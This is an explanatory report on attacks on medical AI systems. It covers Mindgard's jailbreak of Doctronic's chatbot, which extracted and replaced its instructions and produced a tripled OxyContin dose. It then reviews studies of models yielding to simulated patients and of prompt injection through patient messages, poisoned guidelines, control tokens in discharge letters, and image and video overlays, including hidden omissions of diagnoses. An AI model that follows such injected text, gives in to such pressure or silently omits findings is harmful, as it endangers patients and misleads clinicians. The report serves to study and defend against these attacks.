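These replies appeared only in the researchers' own session, but the tripled dose could have reached a human clinician. The researchers got the chatbot to include it in a SOAP note, a standard clinical summary of what the patient reports, what the examination shows, the assessment and the plan. Such a note could then go to a clinician for approval, who might see the dose in a familiar format without seeing the conversation that produced it.

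Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that such targets were "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed the ticket again two days later.

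### The reply from Doctronic and Utah

Doctronic didn't dispute that people can manipulate its chatbot. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that any language model can produce unsafe text under this kind of prompting, and that Mindgard had tested a different product from the one in Utah. In the pilot, he said, the software takes the list of medicines from the patient's records, and the AI can only renew existing prescriptions. Other checks compare the dose with external clinical databases, and cases with unusual behaviour go to a physician. A second AI system monitors conversations for danger.

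He also argued that producing text is not the same as issuing a prescription. Mindgard's messages changed what the chatbot wrote in one session and did not affect other users. The pilot is limited to a fixed list of about 190 drugs. Every Doctronic programme excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, regardless of what appears in a conversation or a note. Elsewhere in the country, a licensed physician reviews each prescription before authorizing it.

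The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a similar account on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It says the AI may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change treatment plans. The office reviewed Mindgard's report and concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". It added that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

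### What each side's evidence shows

Mindgard's results are good evidence about the public chatbot. A user's messages led it to recite and then replace the deployer's instructions, which is a hierarchy failure. The OxyContin dose was unsafe but is harder to classify, because the published accounts include no rule about opioid doses, and the model may have followed false guidance because it was instructed to follow current guidance. The accounts also include no attack success rate, so it is unclear whether the chatbot complied every time or only after many attempts. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings, but Doctronic agrees that they are possible.

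Mindgard has shown much less about the pilot. When MedCity News put the company's objection to Garraghan, he replied that Mindgard could not "prove or disprove the existence of another instance of the chatbot". He is right that a weakness in the underlying model matters if the other safeguards fail, but that doesn't show they would fail.

Doctronic's defence is plausible because it relies on ordinary software. If the software checks a fixed list of drugs separately from the language model, no message can add OxyContin to that list. However, this account comes from the company itself. In responding to Mindgard, neither Doctronic nor Utah cited an independent attempt to attack the pilot's configuration. Utah's conclusion about "typical users" also doesn't cover the people Mindgard was imitating.

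Even if every limit works as described, each blocks only some kinds of harm:

| Limit in the pilot | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed drug list without controlled substances | A renewal of OxyContin | An unsuitable renewal of a listed drug |
| Renewals only, with no change of dose | A tripled dose | A dose that no longer suits the patient |
| Check against prescription records | A renewal for someone who never had the drug | A false answer about symptoms since the last prescription |
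| Physician review of every request | Errors that the physician notices | False answers that look ordinary |

Pavelle conceded to MedCity News that people might try to obtain improper doses of drugs on the list, but he doubted that there was much of a black market for statins. Patients might also withhold information to avoid an appointment. Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient who didn't mention the ulcer wouldn't need a jailbreak, because the model could follow every rule and still recommend the renewal.

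### The pilot since March

Physician review is the strongest of these limits, and Utah planned to reduce it over time. At launch, the plan was for doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and for the AI to then handle that class alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The article also mentions an early concern that people with substance use disorders would try to manipulate the system.

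On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state, objecting that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to end the pilot, replying that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. The policy office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

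In May the policy office considered making the pilot conditional on access to the health record held by the patient's usual, in-person provider. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) shows that this access was not yet required. With that record, the software could check what a patient says against facts she can't change, even if she argues or lies. A pharmacy database can confirm that she had the drug, but it probably won't show her ulcer.

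Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, and physicians called 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The sample was small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. The figures measure agreement on ordinary requests and provide little evidence about resistance to manipulation. They could even affect that resistance if they lead the company to loosen the system, which co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said it can tune to approve more.

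The first phase lasted longer than originally expected. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. In the second phase, physicians would check 10% of cases. Several drugs have come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, though HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two were removed.

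Utah has approved other companies' pilots. August AI's covers refills, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes limits much like Doctronic's: no controlled drugs, no new prescriptions and no changes of dose. Nolla Health's pilot goes further and issues first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-check at least 10% a month. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme. The ban on new prescriptions is therefore a term of Doctronic's agreement, which lasts 12 months under the draft contract, and other companies may get different terms.

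Mindgard has found the same weakness in another clinical product, Heidi, a scribe that turns consultations into notes. The Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* reports that after Mindgard changed Heidi's system prompt, Heidi explained how to steal a patient's identity and offered diagnostic advice, which a scribe is not supposed to do. This is again a demonstration without a success rate, but it suggests that Doctronic was not unusually careless.

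### Answers that change when challenged

The Doctronic test used deliberate deception. Most patients who argue with a medical chatbot believe what they are saying, and they argue after it has answered. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep to a correct answer when users argue with it.

Five models answered 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. After each answer, the model received one follow-up message and was asked for a final choice. Some follow-ups only asked the model to check its work. Others reported that another source, such as a senior clinician, several colleagues or an answer-checking program, favoured a particular wrong option. A third group added several sentences of background. In the two most damaging versions, this background was medically accurate and didn't contradict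 the correct answer, but it supported the most plausible wrong one. One of these two versions presented the background as material found in a search.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each figure outside the first and last columns is an average over several kinds of follow-up.

| Model | First answer | Asked to recheck | Told that others favour a wrong option | Given misleading background | Background presented as search result |
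|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 24.4 |

Four of the five models scored about the same after rechecking, so an extra turn did little damage by itself. The content of the follow-up mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the passage was steering it towards a particular wrong answer. Medical training did not clearly protect models either, since the scores of the two MedGemma models, which Google built for medical use, also fell sharply.

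The cues affected the models differently. A senior clinician's opinion cut Claude Sonnet 4's score to 54.0% but left GPT-4.1's at 92.0%. A claim about which answer an answer-checking program supposedly preferred cut MedGemma 27B's score to 40.1%. Colleagues' opinions were the weakest cue for all five models, whereas Geng et al. found that the majority's opinion was the strongest cue for formatting instructions. A hospital can't assume that a model that resists one kind of claimed authority will resist another.

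The paper compares these results with those for challenges that arrive in the first message, before the model has answered. Suggesting a wrong answer at that stage left Claude Sonnet 4 at 89.3%. The comparison suggests that timing matters but doesn't isolate its effect, because the early and late suggestions were worded differently. The misleading background had no first-message version, so it's unclear how much of the harm behind the fall to 13.5% came from the timing.

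The study measured wrong medical answers and did not test whether models put a hospital's instructions above a patient's. The general-purpose models had only a short system prompt asking for truthful and accurate advice, and the MedGemma models had none. A doctor should reconsider when a patient produces new test results, and a model that never changed its answer would be dangerous. In this study, however, the question had not changed and the first answer was usually right.

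### Simulated patients who insist

Peng and colleagues came closer to a hospital's situation, because they put a clinical guideline in the system prompt and then had a patient argue against it. The patient was itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to keep asking for one treatment and never accept a refusal. There were three cases, all from emergency care:

- a patient with acute back pain and no warning signs, who wants opioids;
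- a patient with sinusitis that is probably viral, who wants antibiotics;
- a patient with a typical migraine, who wants a CT scan of the head.

The simulated patients used five tactics: fear, stories about friends or other doctors, blunt persistence, acting as though the treatment were already agreed, and citing supposed studies. Each conversation ran for ten exchanges. Nineteen models each played the doctor in 75 conversations, five for every combination of case and tactic, for a total of 1,425. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether the doctor had agreed to the treatment.

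The models gave in during about 36% of conversations overall, but seven did so in less than 10% and six in at least 52%. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Model | CT scan | Antibiotics | Opioids | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 32% | 56% | 46.7% |
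| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 19 models | 44.0% | 37.9% | 27.2% | 36.4% |

Opioids were the hardest to obtain and scans the easiest. Peng and colleagues suspect that models give more weight to the striking risks of addiction and overdose than to the less obvious harms of an unnecessary scan, such as radiation and incidental findings. If they are right, a model's general safety training reinforced the guideline in the opioid case but not in the scan case. It would also do less to reinforce a hospital rule with no obvious danger behind it, such as one about which medicines the assistant may discuss. The experiment can't confirm this, because the three cases differ in other ways too.

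The choice of tactic made little difference. Success rates ranged from 35.1% for acting as though the matter were settled to 39.3% for citing studies. With 285 conversations per tactic, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more, so smaller differences may exist. The choice of model mattered far more. Newer and larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The tactics succeeded 9.3% of the time with GPT-4.1 nano and 46.7% with the more recent GPT-5 mini.

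The scoring seems sound, since two physicians who read 95 of the conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the judges on whether the doctor had given in. The rule is the weaker part of the design as a test of instruction hierarchy. The system prompt told the model to consider evidence-based guidelines, but also that patient satisfaction was important and that the model should balance it with sound advice. A model that ordered a scan to calm a frightened patient broke the guideline but had some support from the same prompt. The model might have followed a flat prohibition more reliably.

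The study also had no control group of patients who described their symptoms and asked for nothing, so a compliance ratio can't be calculated. Mistral Medium 3.1 may have yielded to pressure in every conversation, or it may order scans for migraine whether or not patients ask for them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini refused in all 75 of their conversations, but 0 failures in 75 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.9%. All the models tested date from October 2025 or earlier, so their scores can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The perfect scores do show that a model can keep to a guideline through ten rounds of argument.

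### How small chances accumulate

IH-Benchmark gave GPT-5.4 a failure rate of 1.7% when a user contradicted the system prompt once. A patient who argues contradicts it many times. If the chance that the model yields to each message is *p*, and the messages are independent, the chance that it yields at least once in *n* messages is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If the model fails on a single message with probability *p*, it keeps to its instructions on that message with probability 1 − *p*, and on all *n* messages with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1.7% per message, about 16% of ten-message conversations contain a failure.

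| Chance of yielding per message | 5 messages | 10 messages | 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |

The formula shows why a low single-turn failure rate is only somewhat reassuring. It predicts failures poorly, though, because messages in a conversation are not independent, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

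The formula predicts too many failures when the chance of yielding depends mainly on the request. Suppose a model always yields to one request in five, at the first message, and never yields to the others. The average chance at the first message is 20%, so the formula predicts failure in 89% of ten-message conversations, but the true figure is still 20%. GPT-5 behaved somewhat like this in the simulated emergencies. It yielded in 13 of its 75 conversations, which would correspond to a steady chance of about 1.9% per exchange. A steady chance would have spread the failures across the three cases, but all 13 were about the CT scan.

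Assuming a constant chance of yielding predicts too few failures when a model's resistance weakens as the conversation grows. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each message, the model fails in about 43% of ten-message conversations. A tester who measured only the first message and assumed the rate stayed constant would have predicted 9.6%. In Kariyappa and Suh's experiment, Gemma's compliance declined steeply in this way after eight harmless exchanges.

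The model's earlier replies stay in its input, so they also influence later ones. An early refusal may make further refusals more likely, and a partial concession may do the same for further concessions. Manczak and colleagues found some evidence of this influence when they stacked several challenges in one conversation. They compared the actual loss of accuracy with the loss expected if each combination made the model miss every question that any of its challenges made it miss alone. The actual loss was smaller in 85% of combinations. Some models returned to the right answer after a further challenge.

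Recovery helps in an examination, where only the final answer counts, but it may not help a patient who stops reading once the model agrees, or whose request has already triggered a tool call. It is useful for a hospital to know how often whole conversations fail and at which message the first failure occurs. Peng and colleagues recorded only how often conversations failed, counting agreement in the second round the same as agreement in the tenth. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark of patient pressure, scores every reply. It covers 20 model configurations and 48,000 five-turn conversations, half of them under system prompts that warn the model against sycophancy.

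A patient can also close the chat and start again. This removes the earlier refusals from the input, so attempts in new conversations are closer to independent than repeated attempts in the same conversation. If a request has a 5% chance of succeeding in a new conversation, ten independent attempts give the patient about a 40% chance of at least one success. Limiting the length of a conversation would not prevent this. If one of the ten attempts succeeded, a log that treats each session separately would show nine refusals and one failure without linking them.

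## Instructions hidden in messages, records and images

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the patient using the chatbot writes the text that misleads the model, and the patient may never see it. The text is in material that the model should treat as data, such as a letter to summarise or a guideline to consult, but the model treats it as an instruction. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary data tampering, an old security problem, can become prompt injection when software copies the altered data into a prompt.

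The hidden text can be a command, for example to leave a diagnosis out of a summary, or a false claim, for example that a guideline has changed. In principle, the instruction hierarchy protects against commands, because a model that ranks its instructions correctly will ignore any it finds in a letter. It protects much less against false claims, because the model is supposed to use the information in letters.

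### Four routes to the medication assistant

Suppose an attacker wants the medication assistant to tell the warfarin patient to take two tablets tonight. The attacker can't edit the system prompt but has four other ways to reach the model.

One way to hide instructions is to alter a user's message with a malicious browser extension. Her screen shows only what she typed, and the model can't tell that two people wrote the message.

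An attack through an imported note takes longer but needs no access to her computer. The attacker adds a sentence to a letter from another clinic, perhaps by typing it into a form that the clinic's software copies into its letters. When she later asks about her warfarin, the assistant makes a tool call to retrieve her record, and the results include the letter.

A false guideline can reach many more people. If an attacker adds an altered leaflet on missed doses to the hospital's document store, the retrieval software may select it whenever any patient asks about a missed dose, because it is as relevant as the genuine one.

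The text could also be in an image, such as a scanned letter or a photograph of a tablet box. Models that accept images can read the words in them, including words too small or faint for most people to notice.

### Tampered messages

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated the first route in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. They tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on 12 clinical scenarios. Each dialogue had six turns. It began with the patient's first complaint, and the model gave its main recommendation at the fourth turn and follow-up advice at the sixth. When the patient asked for treatment at the third turn, software added the attacker's text to her message. The researchers ran every scenario on each model three times with the added text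 and three times without it, producing 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

In seven of the twelve scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the other five, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines to justify more dangerous advice, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, or the painkiller meperidine for someone taking an antidepressant that interacts with it.

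The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each did so in all 36 of their injected dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation persisted in 75 of the injected dialogues (69.4%), 31 with Gemini, 30 with GPT-4o mini and 14 with Claude.

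The attack doesn't explain all of that persistence. In the opioid scenarios, models still recommended the drug at the sixth turn in 18 of 36 injected dialogues, but they also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 controls. The result for red ginseng is clearer, because 41 of 45 recommendations persisted and the controls had almost none.

#### Errors in the published counts

The article reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues with extremely high potential harm and 42 of 45 with high potential harm. These totals don't match its list of scenarios, which has five with extremely high potential harm and four with high potential harm. Each scenario produced nine injected dialogues, three on each of three models, so the totals should be 45 and 36, respectively.

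| Harm level | Scenarios | Injected dialogues | Published success | Success with labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The six failed attacks, all against Claude 3 Haiku, support this correction. Three involved thalidomide, which belongs in the extremely high group, and three involved oxycodone in scenarios about severe cough and influenza, which match the high group. Swapping the labels changes the headline figure for the most dangerous scenarios from 91.7% to 93.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

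The counts also show that Claude 3 Haiku's resistance was narrow. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 18 dialogues about thalidomide and methotrexate in pregnancy, and the three failures were all refusals by this model to recommend thalidomide. It must therefore have recommended methotrexate, which can also cause severe birth defects, all three times, although the article's discussion describes it as resisting other drugs in the same risk category. The control figures conflict too, since the breakdown by type of scenario includes only one unsafe recommendation rather than four, but either number is far too small to explain the 102 successful attacks.

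#### The thalidomide test on larger models

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used only the thalidomide scenario and ran it five times per model. Code in the browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message, and the dialogue continued to the fourth turn. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. No model recommended it in any of its five control runs.

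GPT-5 and Gemini referred to the injected material in their first reply. In the four runs where Claude failed, it first referred to the material at the second or third turn. In the remaining run, it began to follow the injected text and then corrected itself. Checking only the first reply would therefore have missed Claude's four failures.

The authors conclude that it is still too early to let patients use medical language models. Fifteen attacked dialogues about one drug, thalidomide, are thin evidence for such a broad claim, and five runs per model leave wide confidence intervals. The result is still striking, because thalidomide is among the best-known causes of birth defects and the models tested were their companies' leading ones at the time.

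The study doesn't show that the models ranked instructions wrongly. Its main text describes no system prompt and no hospital rule that the injected text contradicted. The injected text also arrived in the patient's message, so there was reason to give it the same priority as the rest of her message. The outputs were still unsafe, and a flat rule against recommending drugs in pregnancy might have prevented some of them.

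The threat also depends on what else the attacker can do. A browser extension that can rewrite a patient's question could probably also rewrite the answer on her screen, without involving the model. Injection is more useful to the attacker because the model tailors the false advice to her case and generates reasons to trust it when she asks whether it is safe. But ranking instructions better can't secure a hospital's compromised browsers.

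### Poisoned guidelines

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark from Seoul National University Hospital, covers both direct injection and injection through retrieved documents. It has 9,697 test items built from medical examination questions and research questions. Most are harmless or borderline requests, which help detect over-refusal. The attacks consist of 644 items with hostile text in the user's message and 582 with a poisoned document among the retrieved material.

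Several of the attacks use false authority. Some users pose as medical professionals to override safety rules. Some documents cite invented studies, contain false editorial notes or are made to look like urgent policies from the institution. Others raise a dose slightly or play down a contraindication, without relying on a false source. The paper gives no separate results for these techniques, so it can't show whether false authority works better than a small change to a dose.

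Lee, Jang and Choi used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to score each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least 2, meaning it could mislead someone. They also reported the share of answers scoring at least 3, meaning they could cause serious harm. The table shows both measures for attacks in retrieved documents and only the stricter one for direct attacks, all without added defences. Each figure for direct attacks is based on 67 attacks, and each figure for retrieved documents is based on 64.

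| Model | Direct attack: serious harm | Retrieved document: serious harm | Retrieved document: moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |

The last two columns show why the threshold matters. GPT-5.5 gave no seriously harmful answers after reading a poisoned document, but the judge found moderate harm in two out of five answers. By attack success rate alone, GPT-5.5 seems much closer to Llama than it was on serious harm.

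Direct attacks look far more dangerous in this table, perhaps partly because they concerned different subjects. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 were about emergency triage and the rest about medicines, while almost all the poisoned documents concerned guidelines and research evidence. A wrong answer about chest pain is likely to score higher for harm than a wrong answer about a trial, whichever route the attacker used.

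The scoring adds another difficulty. Answers were counted as harmful when the judge's verdict was unreadable. Llama's 86.6% represents 58 of 67 answers, and the paper's other figures imply that 35 of those 58 had unreadable verdicts. For Qwen 2.5 72B's answers to direct attacks, the main judge found serious harm in about 60% of those with readable verdicts, but a smaller judge from the same family found none. The main judge also classed 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers to poisoned documents as refusals and 26 as at least moderately harmful, so at least 14 answers counted as both. The paper warns against relying on the absolute rates but keeps one coarse finding, that failures caused by retrieved documents are more often of moderate severity than failures caused by direct attacks.

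These tests also begin after the poisoned document has reached the model. For a hospital with such a document in its store, the risk that a relevant question leads to harm because of it is roughly:

**P(document retrieved) × P(harm, given that the document was retrieved)**

Lee, Jang and Choi measured how often a poisoned document led to serious harm once the software had retrieved it. If the software retrieved the document for one relevant question in ten, a 37.5% rate of serious harm would fall to about 4%. They also tested retrieval in collections of ten documents, where three search methods consistently ranked the poisoned one in the top three. A hospital's store may hold thousands of documents, so its retrieval rate could be very different.

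MPIB uses a fixed system prompt, but it scores harm rather than obedience to that prompt. Some of its direct attacks ask the model to disregard earlier safety instructions. A harmful answer to one of these may also be a hierarchy failure, but the score doesn't distinguish hierarchy failures from other harmful answers.

### Letters and health records

A hidden command in a patient's letter tests the lower levels of the hierarchy more directly, because the person asking for a summary outranks the letter. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) put commands into hospital discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma 3 27B. One attack was meant to make the model replace diagnoses in a summary with reassurance, and the other to make it recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug.

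The researchers delivered each attack in two ways. One disguised the attack as a style guide in the middle of the letter, and the other used control tokens, the special markers that help a model tell one kind of text from another. Across 50 letters, the model recommended nifedipine 35 times with the style guide and all 50 times with the control tokens. It never recommended nifedipine when the letters contained no attack.

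With the style guide, the model justified nifedipine in 30 of 50 answers by citing a prescribing note from the institution, which might prompt a careful reader to look for the note. With control tokens, it never mentioned an instruction and listed nifedipine alongside other reasonable treatments. Software that passes control tokens through from a letter lets an outsider imitate the structure that the model relies on to recognise authority.

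Omissions were even harder to detect. A second language model that read only the answers flagged 2 of 50 summaries after the style-guide attack and 1 of 50 after the control-token attack. Two physicians who rated a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the omissions. Someone who compared the summary with the letter would be much more likely to notice an omission, but hospitals use summaries partly so that staff don't have to read every letter.

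Hauke and colleagues also translated the model's internal activity into words and gave this description to the same judge. The judge flagged 49 of the 50 style-guide omissions. The most effective drug attack, which used control tokens, was also the hardest to detect, and the judge flagged only 7 of the 50 answers in which it had produced a nifedipine recommendation.

The harm can go beyond a bad summary when a model acts as an *agent*, planning a task and making a series of tool calls to complete it. For example, agents in the simulated record system of *PhysicianBench* (2026) can read clinical notes, laboratory results and medication orders, and can create new medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The benchmark doesn't test injection, but the same agent can read notes and create orders, so a sentence in an old note could influence a prescription without a clinician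 reading the note first.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested attacks on medical agents. Instructions in the user's message generally worked better than instructions in retrieved notes or tool results, which is what training on the hierarchy should produce. The agents firmly refused explicit requests for personal information but readily accepted instructions to override a patient's allergy. The paper suggests that the agents mistook these instructions for clinical judgement. The mistake is understandable, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to prescribe despite a recorded allergy, and an order alone doesn't show whether the doctor has such a reason.

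This doesn't make records a safe source. Overall, the models that McCauley and colleagues tested outside medicine followed the higher-ranked instruction less often when a tool result contradicted the user than when the user contradicted the system prompt. The two tests used different tasks and compared different levels of the hierarchy. A hospital would need to test both routes on the agent it plans to use.

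### Images and surgical video

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure prompt injection in medical images, though the models it tested are now old. The researchers took liver images from nine patients with clearly visible cancer lesions and tried to make the models overlook the lesions. They put the instructions either in the written prompt or in an image, sometimes in tiny or low-contrast letters. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025 as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*.

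| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 26% | 61% |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint, which covered 297 attacks. Tiny and low-contrast text was about as effective as large, clear text, so an image can look normal to a radiologist and still contain an instruction. The preprint defines attack success as the rise in missed lesions, which gives 70% for GPT-4o. Most other studies count every bad answer after an attack, which would give 89% for the same results. The models also missed many lesions without any attack, and Claude 3 Opus missed about half, so none was ready to read scans.

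A later study used models that performed better before the attack. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested four models on 100 surgical video clips. The tasks included finding needles and sponges, detecting bleeding and polyps, recognising the stage of an operation and judging surgical skill. The attacker's text appeared either in the written prompt or as an overlay on the video, lasting for a moment or the whole clip.

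| Model | No attack | Written prompt | Brief overlay near the start | Overlay throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Even a brief overlay cut o4-mini's score by about a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected, and its output occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video, but its score still fell by 30 percentage points when the overlay stayed on screen.

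Inconspicuous text misled o4-mini as much as an obvious caption did. In ten clips that showed bleeding, the model detected it 80% of the time without an attack. This fell to 50% with either a large caption denying the bleeding or text made to look like the readout of a surgical device. The disguised text had less effect on the other three models. False captions could also make a model miss the absence of bleeding. In clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL correctly recognised that there was none 70% of the time without an attack, but only 3% of the time when a caption claimed there was bleeding.

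These captions were false claims rather than commands. A real surgical display may contain device readings that the model ought to use, so a rule to ignore all text on the screen would protect the model but also make it miss those readings. Asking models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict did not reliably help. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%.

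The models often described these details wrongly when a caption was present. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the attack disrupts the model's perception and doesn't merely override its verdict. But the model may instead have settled on a verdict from the caption and then written a description to fit it. The written descriptions are consistent with both explanations.

Newer models have shown the same weakness with still images in a small test. Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in 19 medical images and got Gemma 3 27B to recommend nifedipine 18 times using the style guide and 9 times using control tokens. These rates aren't comparable with those for the surgical attacks, which changed the description of what was on the screen rather than a drug recommendation.

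### Why plausible clinical text is hard to filter

A filter can look for text that tells a model to disregard its rules, because letters between doctors rarely contain such phrases. But those letters also contain many ordinary instructions to start one drug, stop another or repeat a test, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove the treatment plan. If it removed only odd-looking instructions, it would miss a false plan written in normal medical language. Two physicians rated a sample of passages from the MPIB benchmark for clinical plausibility and gave them an average of 4.19 out of 5.

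Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this problem on 591 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They added one passage that argued for a wrong answer to each case, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the attacker's choice. Two of the eight attacks used orders, and the other six used persuasion. Across all eight, the attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2% against Llama 3.3 70B.

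Having several models discuss each case didn't reliably help. In one system, the attack success rate fell slightly to 26.8% with Qwen but rose to 60.9% with Llama. Discussion can correct an error if some of the models don't share it, but here they all read the same altered record. With Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of clean cases and almost two-thirds of attacked cases.

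In one case, a newborn exposed to HIV should have received the preventive drug zidovudine, but a note citing expert consensus changed the team's recommendation to reassurance. The note contained no command for a filter to find. The best existing defence for each type of attack stopped both types that used commands, but notes like this one still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. One of these defences, PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected text, flagged none of the persuasive passages in MPIB.

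The models usually had the knowledge to reject the passage. When a system had followed a passage, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, and the model rejected it in 84–89% of cases. Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap in Gemma between recognising a conflict and acting on it. A model asked to choose a treatment seems to use the passage as evidence and to examine it properly only when asked to.

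Sakib and colleagues used this to build a defence that separates findings from opinions, checks the opinions against the findings, and removes any that fail. It reduced attack success on the examination questions to between 4% and 7%. But a true opinion can also fail the check if the model doesn't know enough to confirm it. To measure this, the researchers added genuine notes that pointed to the right answer.

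| Questions | No note | True note | True note, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing examination | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest question set | 37% | 83% | 52% |

The figures show how often a team of Qwen models chose the right answer. On the hardest questions, the defence removed most of the benefit of a good note. These are the questions where a hospital would most want its model to use a specialist's letter, and where the model is least able to tell a specialist from an impostor.

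The check also does not verify the findings. If an attacker changes a laboratory value instead of adding an opinion, the false value becomes part of the evidence, and a dangerous recommendation may then be the correct response to that evidence. Sakib and colleagues exclude this kind of tampering from their defence because the hospital has to catch it in the system that supplied the value.

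## Ambiguous and mistaken requests from clinicians

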